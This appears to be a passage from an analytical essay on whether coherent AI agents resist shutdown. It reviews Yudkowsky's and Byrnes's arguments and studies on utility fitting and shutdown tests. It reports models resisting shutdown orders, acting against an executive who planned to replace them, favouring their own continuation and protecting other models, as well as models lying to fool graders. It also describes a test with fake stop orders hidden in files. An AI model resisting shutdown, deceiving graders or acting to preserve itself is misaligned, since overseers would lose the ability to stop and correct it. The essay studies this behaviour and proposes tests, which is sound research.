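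Graders also make mistakes. Suppose the tidying robot gets its 30 points for obeying whenever the grader believes that it stopped, and a false report fools the grader half the time. If the robot ignores an order and lies about it, it scores 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 on average. If it obeys, it scores 60. Training then favours lying, as it would whenever the grader missed more than a third of the lies. Better grading would reverse this, but is harder to provide when the work is too complicated for the grader to follow.

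Byrnes expects a model trained by both checkers and judges to work out from context which kind of grader it faces, and then to satisfy a checker by any means or try to impress a judge. Such a model might accept shutdown in a conversation about safety but work around it during a programming task. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes added that a model trained to imitate records of a ruthless model's work can become ruthless itself, even if no checker ever graded it.

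Much of current training grades conduct as well as results, so it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description very well. That weakens the case for premise 4 as a claim about all capable AI. But the more a company relies on automatic checkers, the more closely its training resembles what he describes. Training on conduct can also teach a model to look obedient without giving it the goal of obeying.

### Predictions that would separate the two views

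If a model shuts down when asked in an ordinary test, that is only weak evidence about who is right. The model may care about obeying, or it may have learned an exception that will break down when it becomes more capable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, objects in its title to predictions that nobody can check until it is too late. But if obedience really is unnatural for good planners, weaker systems should show signs of that.

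One experiment would train a model to accept shutdown and to follow an arbitrary rule, such as dating every file in Roman numerals. Researchers would check that the model had learned both equally well, then train it further on long tasks that were graded only by results and never involved a shutdown order or the date rule. This extra training might make the model forget some of both lessons. But if learning to get around obstacles undermines obedience to shutdown orders, the model should become less willing to shut down while still following the date rule. If both behaviors decline at the same rate, the extra training probably doesn't weaken acceptance of shutdown in particular.

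Researchers could also give models of different abilities the same training on conduct, then test them in situations unlike any in that training. For instance, a model might get the chance to move its work to a server that its owner can't switch off. Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic suggests that more capable models would take that chance more often. If the models instead care about people staying in control, more capable ones should better understand why the move is a problem and refuse more often.

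The two views also predict different behavior when a model chooses training data for its replacement. Suppose one dataset would make the replacement slightly better at its tasks but less willing to shut down. A model with goals only about outcomes should choose that dataset. A model with Byrnes's mixed preferences should reject it, or at least ask its developers first. Researchers testing this would need to make the choice look like ordinary work, because a model that had only learned to please its graders would also ask first when it thought they were watching.

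These experiments could not rule out Yudkowsky's warning that some reasons to resist will occur only to a much more intelligent AI. They could make it less plausible if models remained willing to shut down in unfamiliar situations as they got better at planning. If models became less willing as their planning improved, despite the same training on conduct, developers would have evidence for his view long before they built a superintelligence.

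## What tests of language models show

Researchers have tested language models for coherence and for willingness to shut down, mostly in separate experiments. In the coherence tests, they look for a utility function that fits a model's choices. In the shutdown tests, they interrupt a model's work and record whether it stops.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to say which of two states they would prefer, answering only A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each state.

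They then looked for utilities that fitted these counts. Because a model doesn't always answer the same way, they let the utility of each outcome vary from one choice to the next around an average. If outcome x has average μₓ and variance σₓ², the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For averages of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

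Larger models' choices were easier to fit with a utility function. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a circle like the diner's pizza preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

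This is good evidence that larger models' stated preferences are more transitive, but weaker evidence that they are more complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that can answer only A or B has no option for being unable to rank them. The student torn between law and music could pass this test. Suppose she always takes the law job with the extra $100 over the one without it, but picks at random whenever music is an option. The formula would fit her choices almost perfectly with a huge variance for music and tiny ones for the two law jobs. To find her preferential gap, researchers would have to check whether small improvements settle her choices.

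The test can't support premise 4 either. Its question is about states of the world, so a model that cared how those states came about would have had little chance to show it.

### Changing the wording

Later tests have found high transitivity alongside other kinds of inconsistency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000, which OpenAI's frontier models achieved. But some models chose between nearly identical options by their position on the page. Models also did badly on a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't change how an agent ranks the first two. (This is a different condition from the VNM independence axiom.)

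Scores on tests of the VNM axioms also depend on what researchers tell the model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instructed models to maximise money in its continuity and independence tests. A high score on those tests therefore shows that a model can act as a maximiser when asked to, but not that it already has a maximiser's preferences.

An expected-utility maximiser should treat an operation the same way whether it is described as having a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that switching between wordings of this kind changed seven models' advice on high-stakes decisions substantially more than repeating the same question did. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested each model's moral choices on 12 sets of cases that differed in severity and in the order of presentation. Most of the choices fitted a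 single ranking of moral principles, but no model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model could have coherent preferences on average while its individual choices depended on how the question was worded. Coherence on average wouldn't protect the model from a money pump. If it pays to swap A for B under one wording and pays to swap back under another, a trader who controls the wording can take its money repeatedly.

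### Whether the preferences affect anything else

A model gives up nothing by saying it would rather save one group of people than another, and its answer saves no one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. They first fitted utilities to the stated choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. In the prompt, they told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the entries without being told what the sponsor had promised.

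| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The models could do better or worse work, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly made no clear difference. Even with a chance to save 1,000 lives, they did no better than with nothing at stake.

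Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models. Alternatively, the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have cared about doing the work as asked, regardless of the prize. The latter would be a preference about conduct, which a ranking of world-states leaves out. In each case, utilities fitted to stated choices predicted the models' behavior poorly. But the researchers didn't test the most capable models, and they cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

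*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in games. Preferences fitted to models' answers didn't reliably predict how the models played, and the most consistent error was about how much money the model itself would end up with.

### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, asked whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Suppose the right answer to a question is B, and a model answers it 100 times. If it says C every time, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of its error is variance. The paper measures

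error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, or slightly less so. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

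The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that this measure has little to do with coherence in the usual sense. A model that made one mistake in a million answers, never the same one twice, would score close to 1, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. The post also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply from the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

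The critics are right that this isn't the coherence in premise 1, since a model can make scattered mistakes in physics and still rank outcomes consistently. But in one of the paper's examples, the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and its response changed almost every time. Any one of those answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has a settled preference about disconnection.

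### Telling models to shut down

The best-known shutdown experiment is reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

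Schlatter and colleagues then explicitly told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When they made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67%. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a similar set-up in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When they told the models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, all three complied every time. The models still complied when the researchers added that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied without the clearer instructions if the order to shut down came after they had finished the maths problems.

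In his 2026 paper, Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from Schlatter and colleagues' study. The study used a single task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. He adds that the problem is largely with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with explicit instructions, but without them two other leading models resisted about as often as Grok 4.

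### The latest results

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a much larger test of seven models in *ShutdownMod*. They took 150 recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted an order to stop, and asked each model what it would do next. With six kinds of order and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether an order came from the person in charge.

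With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 3.6% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on another set of tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set. The next table covers Terminal-Bench 2, which had the highest overall rate. Its last column comes from a further test, in which the researchers hid fake orders in files or data that the model read during its task. The correct response was to ignore these orders and continue the task.

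| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

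Fable 5 ignored or refused almost a quarter of the orders to stop that it couldn't verify and none of those it could. This was probably because it doubted who was giving the orders, not because it was trying to stay on. A model that stops for anyone may look safer in a shutdown test, but people could easily sabotage its work by telling it to stop.

On the recordings of developers' work, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every refusal.

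These trials measure how a model responds to a shutdown order it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated people into never giving the order would get a perfect score. Thornley's First Theorem is about that kind of prevention, so low rates of resistance in these trials don't tell us whether its conclusion holds for these models. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, although other models rated the test transcripts based on developers' work about as likely to be tests as they rated transcripts of real use.

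### Three explanations of resistance

A model might resist shutdown because it has a goal it can't achieve once it is off. It might have conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. Or training might have given it a habit of finishing tasks, so that it takes the next step without considering what shutdown would prevent.

Conflicting instructions explain a lot of what happened in the maths experiment. The researchers told the models to solve the problems but warned them that continuing would lead to shutdown. Clarifying which instruction took priority removed nearly all the resistance, and so did delaying shutdown until the work was done. A strong drive to survive should have produced resistance even after these changes. But Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs even after the researchers had told it to let shutdown interrupt its task, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for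 its behaviour.

The habit explanation fits much of the 2026 data. Without the signature check, in 77% of the responses that failed to comply, the model continued its task without refusing or asking for more time. Some models misread the order as a reason to hurry. For example, Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its budget by trying to finish a repair before the budget ran out.

If models carried on purely out of habit, though, they should resist just as much when the work has become pointless. Of the six kinds of order, models resisted least on every set of tasks when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the results. This suggests that many models carry on because they assume someone still wants the work. The orders differed in other ways too, so a better test would change only whether anyone wanted the results.

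Caring about a task for as long as someone wants it done is a goal about outcomes, though a temporary one. In tests on recordings of developers' work, about a quarter of the failures to comply came with the explanation that the task was more important. This resembles the argument for shutdown resistance on a small scale, since the model has a goal and shutdown would interfere with it. But the goal came from the user, and an extra instruction was enough to override it in GPT-5 and o3. A goal that came from training and that instructions couldn't override would be much more worrying, but Biyani and colleagues didn't test for goals of that kind.

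Some evidence suggests that models can resist being replaced even without a task to finish. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, most models acted against a fictional executive who planned to replace them, even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same goals. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

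Imitation is another possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human tendency to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation would require a model to work out that staying on helps it achieve its goals.

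In the models tested so far, unclear instructions and training to finish tasks explain more of the resistance to shutdown than a lasting goal does. These explanations can overlap, because training that rewards finishing tasks could first produce a habit and later a goal.

### Measuring both in the same models

No published study seems to have compared coherence with shutdown behaviour in the same models. Mazeika and colleagues came close by asking models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. But these were stated choices, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

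In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) measured self-preservation as a kind of inconsistency. They showed 23 models the test scores of an old AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the replacement. Most models favoured the system they were assigned, whichever it was, in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, and it usually fell when models reasoned for longer.

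Migliarini and colleagues call this a failure of logical consistency, but a coherent agent that wanted to be the system in use would give the same pair of answers. The answers are inconsistent only if the agent should care about the test scores and not about which system it is. The models may also have been playing the part of an advocate, and they were making recommendations, not facing a real shutdown.

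Comparing separate studies doesn't show a clear link between coherent preferences and resisting shutdown either. OpenAI's frontier models had perfect transitivity scores in one study, and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always stopped when told to in another. Adding one instruction reduced GPT-5's resistance from about nine runs in ten to none, and presumably didn't make its preferences less coherent.

To support the argument, a study would have to start with choices that require the model to give up something, such as time or computing power it needs for its task. It would check for preferential gaps and offer pairs of histories that end in the same state but differ in whether the model obeyed an order. The shutdown test would use orders that the model could verify, make clear that they took priority over its task, and give it a chance to prevent them from arriving.

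If more coherent models resist shutdown more often, that might be because coherence and resistance both increase with ability. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model to choose more consistently in matters unrelated to shutdown, and give another copy a similar amount of training without that aim. If the first copy then tried harder than the second to avoid shutdown, this would be evidence that coherence itself contributes to resistance. But if AI Impacts is right that agents keep much the same preferences as they become more coherent, the effect should depend on whether the model already tended to comply or to resist.

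The fitted utilities should also predict when a model interferes with shutdown. Suppose a model's other choices imply that carrying on is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 6. It has a 50% chance of being ordered to shut down, and could reduce that to 10% by interfering. By the inequality from the three-step model, it should interfere if doing so lowers the value of its task by less than about 1.8, and not otherwise. If models behaved this way across many such choices, their fitted utilities would predict new behaviour as well as describe past behaviour.
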